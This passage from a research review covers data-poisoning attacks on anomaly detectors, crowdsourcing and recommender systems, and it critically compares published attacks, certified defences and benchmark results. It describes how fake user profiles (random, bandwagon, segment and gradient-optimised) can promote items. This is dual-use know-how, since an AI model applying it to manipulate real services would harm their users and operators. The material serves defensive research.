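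They also considered a detector that discards whichever stored point is nearest to the new one, which should preserve more of the older, varied data. They have no exact formula for this case, but in simulations on artificial data the centre still moved in proportion to the number of poison points, and it moved faster when the data had more dimensions.

### Limits on traffic and false alarms

So far the attacker has sent all the new traffic. On a working network, honest traffic keeps arriving and pulls the centre back. Kloft and Laskov model this by letting each new point come from the attacker with probability ν and from an honest user otherwise. They return to the detector that replaces an average point. Once the centre has shifted by *D*, an attacker's point moves it forward by *r*/*n*, and an honest point moves it back by *D*/*n* on average. These effects cancel when ν*r* = (1 − ν)*D*,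 so the expected shift can never exceed

*D* = *r* × ν/(1 − ν)

however long the attack lasts. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the centre by 0.053*r* at most, and a shift of 3*r* would take 75% of the traffic. For the 20 exploits, the formula gives critical shares between 5.5% and 15.2%.

This is a much stronger guarantee than the logarithmic one, since an attacker below the critical share fails no matter how long the attack lasts. But it assumes that honest traffic keeps its original average, and operators discard old data because traffic drifts. The protection also depends on the site. Kloft and Laskov point out that matching even a modest share of the traffic would be expensive on a highly visible site but cheap on a server with a few hundred requests a day.

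The proof also assumes that the detector accepts every honest point. In reality, some honest points end up outside the sphere as it moves, and once the detector rejects them they no longer pull the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard. If the share of honest points that raise alarms exceeds a limit α, the operator restores an earlier safe version of the detector and temporarily stops it learning. They also assume that honest points are spread symmetrically around the original centre. Their bound on the expected shift can then be written as

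*D* ≤ *r* × [ν/(1 − ν) + α] ÷ (1 − α)

With 5% of the traffic and a false-alarm limit of 0.5%, the maximum rises only from 0.053*r* to 0.058*r*. To enforce the limit, the operator has to know how many alarms are false, so Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new traffic for a period such as 24 hours and estimating the false-alarm rate before training on it. An attacker who sets off the safeguard on purpose makes no progress but does stop the detector from adapting.

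### Means, medians and majorities

A single false answer can distort the result when a crowd-labelling system averages its workers' answers. Suppose ten workers estimate the number of people in a photograph. Nine answer 50 and one answers 1,050. The mean is 150, and the false worker can raise it without limit by giving a larger number. The median is still 50. As long as more than half of the answers are honest, the median stays within their range, but once half are false, they can move it without limit. Statisticians call the smallest share of false values that can do this to an estimate its breakdown point. For the mean of *n* answers it is 1/*n*, and for the median it is one half.

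The breakdown point measures only how much bad data it takes to move an estimate without limit. On a scale from 1 to 5, the damage is always limited, and replacing a tenth of the ratings moves the mean by at most 0.4. An attacker can also shift a median considerably without breaking it. If 40 out of 100 workers give absurdly high answers, the median lands among the highest fifth of the 60 honest answers.

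With yes-or-no labels, taking the median is the same as taking a majority vote, and honest workers' mistakes help the attacker. If honest workers are right 70% of the time and the attacker's workers always give the wrong answer, the wrong answer gets more votes on average once the attacker controls about 29% of the workers. Truth discovery methods are meant to do better by estimating which workers are reliable. Several groups have worked out when this is possible if the attacker's workers can cooperate and answer however they like.

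Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, allow almost half of the workers to be adversaries of this kind. At least *n*/2 + 2 of the *n* workers must be honest, so 52 in a crowd of 100. The honest workers follow the one-coin model, in which each one's probability of error is below one half and the same for every task, and each makes mistakes independently of everyone else.

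Their method uses only how often each pair of workers agrees. For workers with error rates ε₁ and ε₂ on yes-or-no tasks,

agreement rate = 1 − ε₁ − ε₂ + 2ε₁ε₂ + 2*c*

where *c* is the covariance of their error probabilities, which measures how far they tend to go wrong on the same tasks. If either worker is honest, *c* is zero. Two honest workers with error rates of 10% and 20% therefore agree on 74% of tasks. The algorithm searches for error rates and covariances that fit all the pairs, with at least *n*/2 + 2 workers who have error rates below one half and no covariance with anyone.

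Kleindessner and Awasthi prove that there is at most one such solution. They also construct a case in which exactly half the workers are honest and there are two solutions. In one, the first half of the crowd is accurate and independent, and the second half is inaccurate and colluding. In the other, the halves swap roles. Both solutions fit the agreement rates equally well, so it is impossible to tell from those rates which half to trust.

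The guarantee requires a lot of data. If every measured agreement rate is within a small distance β of the true one, the estimated error rates are within a constant times β^(1/4) of the true ones. Halving that bound requires a β 16 times smaller, and so about 256 times as many shared tasks. The bound applies to the workers' error rates rather than to the labels, which are computed afterwards by a vote weighted by those rates.

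Later researchers have looked for adversaries in similar statistics. Without the covariance term, the agreement formula rearranges to

2 × agreement rate − 1 = (1 − 2ε₁)(1 − 2ε₂)

so each entry in a table of all pairs is the product of one number for each worker, a structure called rank one. Ma and Olshevsky (2020), in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, give necessary and sufficient conditions for recovering such a table when only some of its entries are known and an unknown subset of those is arbitrarily wrong. They then apply the results to crowdsourcing. Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, also use statistics on how pairs of workers respond, but let a worker's error rate depend on the right answer. They demonstrated their method on synthetic and real datasets containing large numbers of adversaries.

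### When a majority is not enough, and when it is not needed

An honest majority in the whole crowd does not protect every task. *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) shows that *k* adversaries can make themselves indistinguishable from *k* honest workers, even when the honest workers never make mistakes. Suppose only two honest workers have labelled a batch of photographs. Two adversaries label everything those two have labelled, giving the opposite answers on that batch and the same answers everywhere else. The two pairs now have equally good records, so no method can tell from the answers which pair is honest. It can only guess the labels for the batch, even if a thousand honest people have labelled other photographs.

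The damage depends on which workers labelled which tasks. Jagabathula and colleagues prove that *k* adversaries can always affect at least a certain number of tasks, whatever method combines the labels, provided that it judges workers and tasks only by the labels. They also designed a method under which adversaries can affect at most a constant multiple of that number. The proof of this limit assumes that every honest worker is either perfectly reliable or guessing at random.

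The method penalizes workers on tasks where the answers conflict. A gentler version divides one penalty among everyone who gave the same answer, so those in the majority receive smaller penalties. Adversaries can exploit this, and in one example the gentler version classifies all of them as honest. The robust version instead gives the whole penalty to one worker on each side, chosen so that the penalties are spread as evenly as possible. On five real datasets, removing up to ten workers with the highest penalties improved the accuracy of standard methods by 9.8% on average. This suggests the method helps against ordinary bad workers, but it is not evidence about planned attacks.

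An operator who can check some of the work does not need a majority of raters to be reliable. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, consider a manager who wants to pick out the best items, such as the top tenth, from a large collection when only a fraction α of the raters is reliable. The manager assigns items to raters at random and also rates a few. Reliable raters roughly agree on which items are best, so they form one large cluster, and at most 1/α separate clusters of that size can exist. The manager uses their own ratings to choose which cluster to trust.

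Steinhardt and colleagues explain that the manager needs those ratings when fewer than half of the raters are reliable. Adversaries could imitate the reliable raters exactly but with the items shuffled, and the fake cluster would look as consistent as the real one.

In the theorem, β is the fraction of items the manager wants and ε is the acceptable loss in their average quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. When there are as many items as raters, the manager succeeds with 99% probability if the numbers of ratings are at least constant multiples of

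1/(βα³ε⁴) per rater and log(1/αβε)/(βε²) for the manager

Neither number grows with the size of the crowd, which Steinhardt and colleagues call surprising, but they can still be very large. If a fifth of the raters are reliable, the manager wants the top tenth and ε is 0.1, setting the unspecified constants to 1 gives 12.5 million ratings per rater and about 6,200 for the manager. Steinhardt and colleagues say their figure for raters is probably higher than necessary. The result shows that a reliable minority can be enough in principle, but it does not establish how many ratings are needed in practice. It also does not apply directly to review sites, where people choose what to rate.

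### Certified recommenders

Recommenders can also use voting to limit the harm fake users can do. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) draws a random subset of users, trains a recommender on their ratings alone and has it choose one item for each user in the subset. It repeats this many times, then recommends to each user the ten items chosen most often for them. The individual recommenders can use any algorithm. A fake user can influence only the recommenders trained on subsets that include it, so the other recommenders' votes don't change.

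Jia and colleagues use the vote counts to calculate a certificate for each user, which guarantees that at least a certain number of the ten items will stay on the list if an attacker adds up to *e* fake users. The guarantee holds no matter how many items the fake users rate, what ratings they give, or how much the attacker knows.

MovieLens-100k, a dataset of about 100,000 film ratings, has 943 users, and Jia and colleagues draw subsets of 200 users. If an attacker adds one fake user, about 21% of the subsets that include a given real user are corrupted, meaning they also contain a fake user. With five fake users the share is 69%, and with ten it is 90%. In the worst case, the attacker controls every vote from the corrupted subsets. To push an item off a list of ten, the attacker must raise ten others above it and so must split the votes among them. An item chosen by every clean subset is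 therefore safe until the corrupted subsets outnumber the clean ones by more than ten to one.

For this dataset and these settings, that point comes at 11 fake users, so the theorem cannot guarantee even one item on anybody's list against more than 10, or about 1.1% of the real users. For MovieLens-1M, with 6,040 users and subsets of 500, the same calculation gives a maximum of 27, or about 0.45%. Most users will have less protection, since their votes are spread over many items. Smaller subsets would raise the limits because fewer of them would contain a fake user, but each recommender would have less data to learn from.

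The proof adapts an earlier one for classifiers that also take a vote among many models trained on random subsets. Applied directly to recommenders, the earlier proof treats each item separately and doesn't account for the attacker having to divide votes among several items. On a larger dataset, with about 10 million ratings, it gave no guarantee against even one fake user.

The voting system reduces accuracy only slightly when there is no attack. Jia and colleagues compared ordinary and voting versions of two algorithms, one that compares items and one called Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR). They measured precision, the share of the ten recommended items that appeared among ratings they had held back for testing.

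| Dataset and algorithm | Ordinary version | Voting version |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100k, item-based | 33.1% | 33.3% |
| MovieLens-100k, BPR | 35.0% | 35.2% |
| MovieLens-1M, item-based | 27.0% | 26.3% |
| MovieLens-1M, BPR | 32.4% | 36.3% |

These tests used larger subsets of 300 and 1,000 users, which lower the maximum numbers of fake users to 6 and 13. Jia and colleagues report that subset size made little difference to accuracy without an attack, so smaller subsets would probably have been about as accurate. The bigger drawback is the amount of computation. They trained 100,000 recommenders for each of the two datasets, because estimating the votes from fewer gives weaker certificates. For the dataset of 10 million ratings, they trained only 1,000 because each took more computation.

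A certificate also offers little assurance against attacks with the most common motive, promoting a single product. If it guarantees nine of the ten items on a list, one place remains open, which is all the seller needs. Jia and colleagues restrict their claims to attacks on overall performance. They do not prove a limit on how many real users could see a promoted item, which they leave for future work.

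Calculating the certificate also requires clean ratings, so an operator who suspects that the data already contains fake users cannot run the calculation on it as it is. The theorem covers only added accounts, so it does not apply if an attacker takes over real accounts or pays their owners to change old ratings.

Finally, somebody has to choose *e*. The smallest of Lam and Riedl's attacks used 25 fake users, close to the highest number the certificate could cover on MovieLens-1M, and a service with free registration has no reason to expect an attacker to stop there. The crowd-labelling theorems have the same gap, because an attacker who can register any number of workers can outvote any fixed number of honest ones. The proofs show how much harm a given number of false accounts can do, but the operator has to limit that number by other means, such as a fee or an identity check for each new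 account.

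## Simulated attacks on rating-based recommenders

The theorems in the previous section bound the damage any attack could do. To find out what particular attacks achieve, researchers simulate them on public datasets of ratings. They choose one or more target items, train a recommender and count how many users are recommended a target. They then add fake users, train the recommender again on the combined data and repeat the count. No real customer sees the recommendations, and no website checks whether the new accounts belong to real people, but researchers can test many attacks on the same data and change one condition at a time.

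### Simple attacks

The early attacks followed fixed recipes, which differ in how the fake user rates items other than the target. *Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines four of them. In the random attack, the fake user rates randomly chosen items, called fillers, around the average of all ratings on the service. The average attack rates each filler around that item's own average, so the attacker has to know those averages. The bandwagon attack adds top ratings for a few very popular items, which makes the fake user resemble many real users. The segment attack aims at an audience with a particular taste. To promote a new horror film, for example, the attacker would give top ratings to it and to a few well-known horror films, and the lowest rating to every filler.

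Lin and colleagues note that the random, average and bandwagon attacks work better on recommenders that compare users than on those that compare items. An item-based recommender treats two films as similar if the same people rated them alike, and random fillers do not make the target similar to any particular film. The segment attack makes the target similar to the horror films, because every fake user gives them all the same high rating and rates everything else low.

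They tested the recipes on three small datasets: MovieLens-100k, the film site FilmTrust (780 users and 721 items) and Amazon's reviews of car products (2,928 users and 1,835 items). They added 50 fake users to each dataset, equal to 5.3%, 6.4% and 1.7% of the real users respectively. For each dataset they drew five targets at random and five more from items with almost no ratings (at most one on MovieLens, two on FilmTrust and three on Amazon). The table shows the HR@10 after each attack on NMF, a version of matrix factorisation. The last row shows their own attack, AUSH, which uses a neural network to generate the fake ratings.

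| Attack | MovieLens, random targets | MovieLens, rarely rated targets | FilmTrust, random | FilmTrust, rarely rated | Car products, random | Car products, rarely rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.0% | 52.8% | 31.4% | 21.6% | 4.1% | 0.9% |
| Average | 17.9% | 44.2% | 22.4% | 12.5% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Bandwagon | 12.6% | 49.0% | 20.5% | 15.0% | 3.0% | 0.1% |
| Segment | 3.8% | 34.5% | 19.8% | 12.7% | 11.3% | 5.4% |
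| AUSH | 18.5% | 50.6% | 28.2% | 19.6% | 5.4% | 0.9% |

No attack has the highest figure in all six columns. The random attack requires the least knowledge, yet it has the highest figure in three of them. The average attack beats it only for randomly chosen MovieLens films. The segment attack does best on car products and worst on MovieLens. Each figure is an average over only five targets, so a different sample of items could change the ranking.

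On MovieLens, the choice of target mattered more than the choice of attack. The random attack put an ordinary film on 10% of users' recommendation lists and a rarely rated one on 53%. Fake users outnumbered the rarely rated film's honest raters by at least 50 to one. But on the other two datasets, rarely rated items were harder to promote than ordinary ones with all of these attacks.

### Optimised attacks

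Li and colleagues tested their gradient attacks on a much larger MovieLens dataset, with 20 million ratings of 27,000 films by 138,000 users. They measured how much the attacks changed the predicted ratings of films that users had not rated, and the average predicted rating of one target film. They chose the target from films with an average prediction near 0.8 on a scale from −2 to 2. For comparison, they created fake users who gave random ratings to random films.

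Both versions of the gradient attack did more damage than random ratings on both measures. The plain version disturbed the predictions most. The version that imitates real users disturbed them slightly less, but a statistical test did not distinguish its choice of films from that of real users. The attack disturbed the predictions slightly less when it also had to keep one film's rating low. Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern with nuclear norm minimisation, which they tested on only 1,000 users and 1,700 films because it takes more computation.

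In these results, optimised ratings had more effect than uniformly random ones. Random ratings are a weaker attack than the average or bandwagon attack, so the results do not show that optimisation beats either of those. A higher average prediction also does not show how many users would see the film.

Fang and colleagues measured hit ratios instead. They used 88,639 ratings of 15,442 items by 8,844 customers from Amazon Digital Music, and 504,713 ratings of 25,229 items by 11,534 users from Yelp. They chose ten target items at random, gave each fake user 20 filler items and averaged the results over the targets. In the main test, the attacker knows all the ratings, the algorithm and its settings. Before the attack, HR@10 was 0.17% on Music and 0.15% on Yelp. The table compares the plain gradient attack by Li and colleagues with three versions of the S-attack, which sum the ranking loss over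 different sets of real users.

| Dataset and attack | 0.3% fake users | 0.5% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music, older gradient attack | 1.1% | 9.5% | 18.0% | 36.8% | 57.0% |
| Music, 400 random users | 1.4% | 9.4% | 20.5% | 35.1% | 56.5% |
| Music, all users | 5.0% | 13.6% | 24.9% | 40.2% | 58.3% |
| Music, 400 influential users | 5.4% | 15.2% | 25.7% | 41.7% | 60.2% |
| Yelp, older gradient attack | 2.2% | 16.2% | 41.6% | 49.2% | 64.4% |
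| Yelp, 400 random users | 2.6% | 16.5% | 41.7% | 49.2% | 65.3% |
| Yelp, all users | 6.2% | 23.0% | 43.2% | 53.2% | 68.1% |
| Yelp, 400 influential users | 6.4% | 22.6% | 44.2% | 54.3% | 68.1% |

The best-known result is for Yelp, where the influence attack raised HR@10 from 0.0015 to 0.2262 with an attack size of 0.5%, or about 58 fake users. The average target went from appearing in about 17 users' top-10 lists to about 2,600. Fang and colleagues describe this as a 150-fold improvement.

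Influence functions contributed little of the improvement over the older gradient attack. On Yelp, at the same attack size, the older attack gave 0.1623 and the ranking loss over all users gave 0.2304, slightly higher than the influential subset. On Music at 3%, the older attack reached 0.3681, the ranking loss over all users 0.4015 and the influential subset 0.4172, so about two thirds of the improvement came before the influence step. The influence scores do seem to reduce the number of users the search needs, because 400 users selected by score from Yelp's 11,534 gave about the same result as all of them.

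Even the advantage of the ranking loss is hard to interpret. Fang and colleagues attribute it to the fact that the older attacks try to manipulate every missing rating, while theirs targets recommendation lists. But Li and colleagues also designed a version of their attack that promotes chosen items. If the comparison used the version that disturbs all predictions, the older attack was optimised for a different goal. The comparison also left out the random, average and bandwagon attacks, so it doesn't measure how much an attacker gains by optimising at all.

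Adding fake accounts helped attackers more than using a better algorithm. On Yelp, the older attack with about 115 fake users reached 41.6% of recommendation lists, nearly twice as many as the influence attack with 58. The better algorithm helped most when accounts were scarce. With fake users at 0.3%, the influence attack's hit ratio was almost three times the older attack's on Yelp and five times on Music, but at 5% it was only about 6% higher on either dataset.

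Fang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows that the service uses matrix factorisation but does not know the length of the vectors and sees only some of the ratings. The attacker sees the ratings closest to the target item, starting with ratings of the target itself, then the same people's ratings of other items, and so on outwards. With an attack size of 3%, the hit ratio rose as the attacker saw more ratings. The attack still outperformed the stealthier attack by Li and colleagues, and a wrong guess about the vector length made little difference. This way of choosing the visible ratings probably favours the attacker, since a random sample of the same size would include fewer of the people who rated the target.

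### Transfer to other recommenders

Tang and colleagues assumed an attacker who has the dataset but doesn't know the victim model, and so designs the poison on a surrogate. They used Gowalla check-ins by 13,100 users at 14,000 venues, which record visits rather than star ratings, and added 131 fake users, equal to 1% of the number of real users. The attack promotes a set of five venues, and a user counts as a hit if at least one of them appears in that user's list of 50 recommendations.

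The attack was tested on six recommenders. Two were of the same types as the surrogate models: matrix factorisation, and an autoencoder that works on each item's list of visitors. Three others also learn vectors or compressed representations. Neural collaborative filtering combines user and item vectors with a neural network, the variational autoencoder reconstructs each user's record from a compressed version, and metric learning recommends the items whose vectors lie closest to the user's. The sixth, item-based collaborative filtering, compares items directly and learns no vectors.

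In a simple attack, each fake user visited the target venues and some random others. This sometimes worked, but its effect varied widely between recommenders. The strongest poison overall came from matrix factorisation with unrolling through the last 10% of training. The table shows its effect on the most popular 5% of venues and on the least popular half.

| Recommender under attack | Popular venues, before | Popular venues, after | Unpopular venues, before | Unpopular venues, after |
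|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation (same type as surrogate) | 10.14% | 14.05% | 0.05% | 1.83% |
| Item autoencoder | 10.43% | 12.68% | 0.05% | 1.39% |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 11.77% | 12.54% | 0.18% | 1.75% |
| Variational autoencoder | 9.57% | 16.82% | 0.25% | 1.14% |
| Metric learning | 11.59% | 15.95% | 0.19% | 1.74% |
| Item-based | 14.98% | 25.54% | 0.69% | 1.94% |

The poison raised the hit ratio on every recommender, including the deep ones. For popular venues, it affected the item-based recommender most, even though that model is the least like the surrogate. Other poison was much less effective there, so transfer to a different type of model is not necessarily easy. Tang and colleagues included metric learning because it measures distance, whereas the surrogate multiplies vectors, but the difference hardly mattered. They suggest that the fake users pull the target's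 vector towards those of real users, which both shortens the distance and raises the product. Poison from the item autoencoder worked especially well on the variational autoencoder, perhaps because their structures are similar.

These gains are far smaller than those of Fang and colleagues, although a hit was easier to score. With 1% fake users, the influence attack put a single Yelp item on 44% of lists of ten, while the largest gain in the Gowalla table is under 11 percentage points for five venues and lists of 50. One likely reason is that the models handle missing data differently. The Yelp recommender learns only from existing ratings, so fake ratings largely determine the vector of a target item that has few honest ones. The Gowalla surrogate also counts each missing visit as weak evidence against the venue. In Tang's toy test, a recorded click had 20 times the weight of a missing one.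 With the same weights on Gowalla, the 131 fake visits to a venue would have a total weight of 2,620, against about 13,000 for the real users who had never been there.

On the toy data, Tang and colleagues also measured how well the poisoned recommender predicted held-out items that real users had chosen. The attack barely changed this accuracy, so an operator who monitored only overall accuracy would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

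### How unpopular targets inflate the ratios

The 150-fold increase on Yelp is due in large part to the targets' low starting point. With 25,229 items competing for ten places, the average item appears on only 0.04% of lists. The Gowalla results show that such ratios can mislead. On matrix factorisation, the unpopular venues' hit ratio rose 37-fold and the popular venues' rose by only 39%. Yet the attack on popular venues reached more than twice as many extra users, with a gain of 3.9 percentage points compared with 1.8 for unpopular venues. Tang and colleagues conclude that unpopular items are harder to promote, and their results in percentage points support this for five of the six recommenders. The exception is neural collaborative filtering, where unpopular venues gained 1.6 points and popular ones gained 0.8.

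Even an attack size of 0.5% can also supply most of a target item's ratings. The average Yelp item in Fang's data has 20 ratings, so 58 fake users who each give it a top rating would supply about three quarters of its total. On Music, where the average item has fewer than six ratings, an attack size of 3% adds 265 fake ratings, or about 98% of the total. Fang and colleagues chose targets at random, and most items in such datasets have fewer ratings than the average, so the fake share would usually be even higher. An item with thousands of honest ratings would be a much harder target, as the worked example with 4,000 honest users showed.

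Small catalogues also distort the figures. A list of ten items covers 1.4% of FilmTrust's 721 items but only 0.04% of Yelp's, so the average FilmTrust item has a hit ratio 35 times higher before any attack. Lin and colleagues report hit ratios after the attack without the clean system's ratios alongside, which makes it difficult to separate the attack's effect from that of catalogue size.

### Learned profiles

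The gradient attacks calculate ratings for one target at a time. A learned generator is a neural network trained on real profiles to produce whole fake ones, or large parts of them. Many use a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces profiles and a second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The two networks train against each other, so the fake profiles increasingly resemble real ones.

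AUSH, the attack by Lin and colleagues, uses a real user as the template for each fake profile. It copies some of that user's ratings as fillers, and a generator adds ratings for a few chosen items, such as popular films in the target's category. The target is then given the top rating. Three terms guide the generator's training. The first rewards ratings close to the real user's, the second rewards profiles that fool the discriminator, and the third pushes the ratings of the chosen items towards the maximum. The third term is meant to reach people who already like those items, which would suit a seller who wants to win customers from particular competitors.

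None of these terms measures whether the target rises in anybody's list, so AUSH is trained more directly to disguise the fake profiles than to promote the target. This shows in the first table, where AUSH has the highest hit ratio against NMF in one column out of six, although it is never the weakest. Its results are stronger against a neural version of matrix factorisation. With random targets, it put the target in the lists of 17.0% of users on MovieLens and 36.1% on FilmTrust, compared with 11.1% and 23.4% for the best simple attack. On car products, however, it reached 2.5% of users, compared with 4.3% for the random attack.

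Lin and colleagues also claim that AUSH affects fans of the chosen items much more than other users, and that the simple attacks cannot do this. Their NMF results contradict the second claim. For rarely rated MovieLens films, AUSH reached 60% of the fans and 51% of all users, while the random attack reached 67% and 53%. On the neural version with random MovieLens targets, AUSH reached a smaller share of the fans (11.7%) than of all users (17.0%).

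Lin and colleagues compared AUSH with two standard generative networks that create profiles from random noise. In attacks on NMF using MovieLens data, neither network got a target item onto any recommendation list. Copying real people's ratings, as AUSH does, seems to help a great deal, perhaps because profiles made from noise lack the combinations of tastes that link fake accounts to real ones.

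A later attack, Leg-UP, keeps the templates and adds a surrogate recommender, which AUSH lacks. Its generator is trained both to fool the discriminator and to raise the target's rank in the surrogate's predictions. It also learns each fake user's cutoffs between star ratings, such as four and five, because rounding the ratings after training can undo part of the optimisation. Leg-UP is therefore another way to solve the two-level problem, and its success again depends on how well the surrogate matches the real system.

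### Attacks on a shared benchmark

Each of these groups chose its own data, targets and rival attacks, and each found that its own attack did best overall. In *RecAD*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023) built a common software library to make such comparisons fairer. They ran the four simple attacks, Tang's attack (which they call AIA), AUSH, Leg-UP and a generative network called WGAN on three datasets. The table gives the percentage of users whose first 10 or first 50 recommendations included the target.

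| Attack | MovieLens-1M, first 10 | MovieLens-1M, first 50 | Yelp, first 10 | Yelp, first 50 | Amazon games, first 10 | Amazon games, first 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50% | 2.97% | 1.14% | 3.75% | 0.00% | 0.03% |
| Random | 0.50% | 2.28% | 0.78% | 2.14% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Average | 0.16% | 1.67% | 0.53% | 1.69% | 0.85% | 4.63% |
| Bandwagon | 0.59% | 2.67% | 0.66% | 2.57% | 0.50% | 5.23% |
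| Segment | 0.69% | 2.88% | 0.57% | 1.53% | 3.97% | 6.75% |
| WGAN | 0.23% | 1.49% | 1.43% | 2.54% | 16.46% | 20.43% |
| AIA | 0.78% | 4.59% | 1.87% | 4.65% | 4.41% | 42.78% |
| AUSH | 0.71% | 4.34% | 1.35% | 3.93% | 5.83% | 43.92% |
| Leg-UP | 0.94% | 2.83% | 0.68% | 1.62% | 18.47% | 22.86% |

AIA and AUSH beat all four simple attacks in every column, even though they had access to only 20% of the data and the simple attacks had no such restriction. This is the best evidence here that optimised or learned profiles have an advantage over fixed recipes. On Yelp, every simple attack left the target on fewer lists than no attack did. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the randomness of the recipes. Another possible reason is that each fake account also adds records for its filler items, which compete with the target for places on the list.

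Even the best attacks had little effect on the two larger datasets, adding 0.44 percentage points to HR@10 on MovieLens-1M and 0.73 on Yelp. The attacks reached a large share of users only on Amazon's games dataset, which has about 7 ratings per item, compared with 39 on Yelp and 153 on MovieLens-1M. Attacks were therefore more effective where items had fewer ratings, which is consistent with honest ratings diluting fake ones, but the three datasets also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot establish the cause.

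The attacks' ranking also depends on the length of the list. On the Amazon games dataset, Leg-UP looks four times as effective as AIA in the first ten places, but AIA reaches nearly twice as many users in the first fifty. Wang and colleagues describe AIA and AUSH as the best performers on every measure and dataset, but their own figures for the first ten places contradict this. They attribute Leg-UP's uneven results to the difficulty of training three networks together.

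The benchmark leaves it unclear how dangerous these attacks are. Wang and colleagues report these results without giving the attack size or naming the recommender under attack, and they did not include the gradient attacks by Fang or Li. On Yelp data, they report a gain of less than one percentage point, while Fang reports 22. The two studies differ in their Yelp samples, recommenders and attackers' knowledge, and no experiment changes these one at a time.

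Wang and colleagues varied the attacker's knowledge and found that AIA and Leg-UP generally became more effective as the attacker trained them on more of the real data, with one small dip for AIA at 50%. Together with Fang's partial-knowledge test, this suggests that showing strangers less of users' activity would make such attacks harder.

### One round of training

These hit ratios describe a recommender that trains only once on the poisoned data. A real service retrains, and by then some of the people who saw the promoted item have reacted to it. In the earlier example of a single item with four honest ratings of 2, four fake users who each rate it 5 raise the prediction from 1.6 to 3.11. If the higher prediction puts the item in front of twenty more people who also rate it 2, the prediction falls to 2.34 after the next training run. Without the fakes, the same honest ratings would give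 1.92. The attack loses nearly three quarters of its effect because the people it reaches rate the item low.

In a service that records clicks, the same exposure might strengthen the attack. A user who opens the promoted item out of curiosity adds a positive record, even if they dislike the item, and the next model may then recommend it to more people. An attacker might need the fake accounts only long enough to start this process. A single round of training cannot show which effect would be stronger, because real users' ratings and clicks in a stored dataset don't change in response to what the recommender shows them.

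## Simulated attacks on graph, sequence and language-model recommenders

The attacks in the previous section target recommenders that learn from a table of ratings. Other recommenders also learn from chains of links between users and items, from the order of people's clicks, or from the text of reviews and product descriptions, which gives an attacker more data to falsify. Researchers have tested attacks on these systems in much the same way, on stored datasets with a single round of training.

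### Random walks on a graph

In a graph recommender that uses random walks, each link between a user and an item has the rating as its weight. The walk for Ana starts at her node. At every step the walk jumps back to Ana with a fixed restart probability α. Otherwise it follows one of the links at its current node, and a link with twice the weight is twice as likely. In the long run the walk spends a stable share of its time at each node, and the service recommends the items with the largest shares that Ana has not yet rated. These shares *p* satisfy

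*p* = (1 − α) *Q*ᵀ*p* + α*e*

where *Q* holds the probability of each step, with one row per starting node, and *e* is 1 for Ana and 0 for every other node.

An example graph has five nodes: the users Ana and Ben and the films P, Q and S. Ana has rated only P, giving it a 5. Ben gave P a 5, Q a 4 and S a 1. If we ignore restarts, a walk from Ana must go to P first. It then moves to Ben with probability 1/2, and from Ben to S with probability 1/10. The walk therefore has a 5% chance of being at S after three steps, compared with 20% for Q.

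Now a fake user joins and gives both P and S a rating of 5. A third of the walks that leave P go to the fake user, and half of those continue to S. The chance of being at S after three steps rises to 20%, while the chance for Q falls to 13%. With a restart probability of 0.3, the long-run share also rises for S and falls for Q.

| | Film Q | Film S |
|---|---|---|
| After three steps, before the attack | 20% | 5% |
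| After three steps, after the attack | 13% | 20% |
| Long-run share, before the attack | 4.6% | 1.1% |
| Long-run share, after the attack | 2.9% | 4.4% |

One fake account is enough to replace Q with S at the top of Ana's list. If the fake user had rated Q instead of P, three-step walks would not have reached S any more often than before, because Q is too far from Ana. A popular filler film puts the fake user close to many people at once, but it also has many other links. If 100 real users gave it the same rating as the fake user, only one in 101 of the walks leaving it would go to the fake user. The best filler items therefore balance these two effects.

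In *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, Fang, Gong and colleagues (2018) compute that balance. Their method is the forerunner of the S-attack and shares most of its steps, but it ranks items by their long-run shares and sums the loss over all users who have not rated the target. Differentiating the equation for *p* shows how each of the fake user's ratings would change those shares.

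The experiments used MovieLens-100k and Amazon's Instant Video ratings, the latter covering 5,073 users and 10,843 items. Each fake user rated ten filler items, and each result is an average over ten target items. Unpopular targets had at most five ratings. The table shows the HR@10 when the attacker knows the ratings, the algorithm and the restart probability, and adds one fake user for every 100 real ones.

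| Dataset and targets | No attack | Random attack | Optimised attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, random targets | 0.22% | 0.30% | 0.69% |
| MovieLens, unpopular targets | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.42% |
| Instant Video, random targets | 0.19% | 3.77% | 6.25% |
| Instant Video, unpopular targets | 0.01% | 3.17% | 5.76% |

The last row is the source of the paper's headline claim that 1% fake users can get an item recommended to 580 times more people. The average target went from less than one user's list to about 292 users' lists. The random attack, which needs no optimisation, already reached about 161 users, a 317-fold increase. The 580-fold figure is imprecise because the starting value is rounded to 0.0001. The true value could be anywhere between 0.00005 and 0.00015, which would put the increase between about 380-fold and 1,150-fold.

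The 51 fake users also supplied at least 91% of an unpopular target's ratings. The attack had much less effect on MovieLens, where films have 59 ratings on average, compared with 4.5 for Instant Video items. Even with 5% fake users, it put an unpopular film on only 1.3% of MovieLens users' recommendation lists.

Adding more filler items did not reliably strengthen the attack. It weakened the attack on MovieLens, while on Instant Video the hit ratio rose and then fluctuated. Fang and colleagues left the explanation to future work. The graph's structure may explain these results, because each extra filler item brings more walks to the fake user but also gives them another way to leave without visiting the target.

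### With less knowledge of the graph

In the test of partial knowledge, the attacker knew that the service used random walks but not its restart probability. Poison designed for a probability of 0.3 worked best when the service used that value. It was somewhat less effective at other values but still far more effective than the simple attacks.

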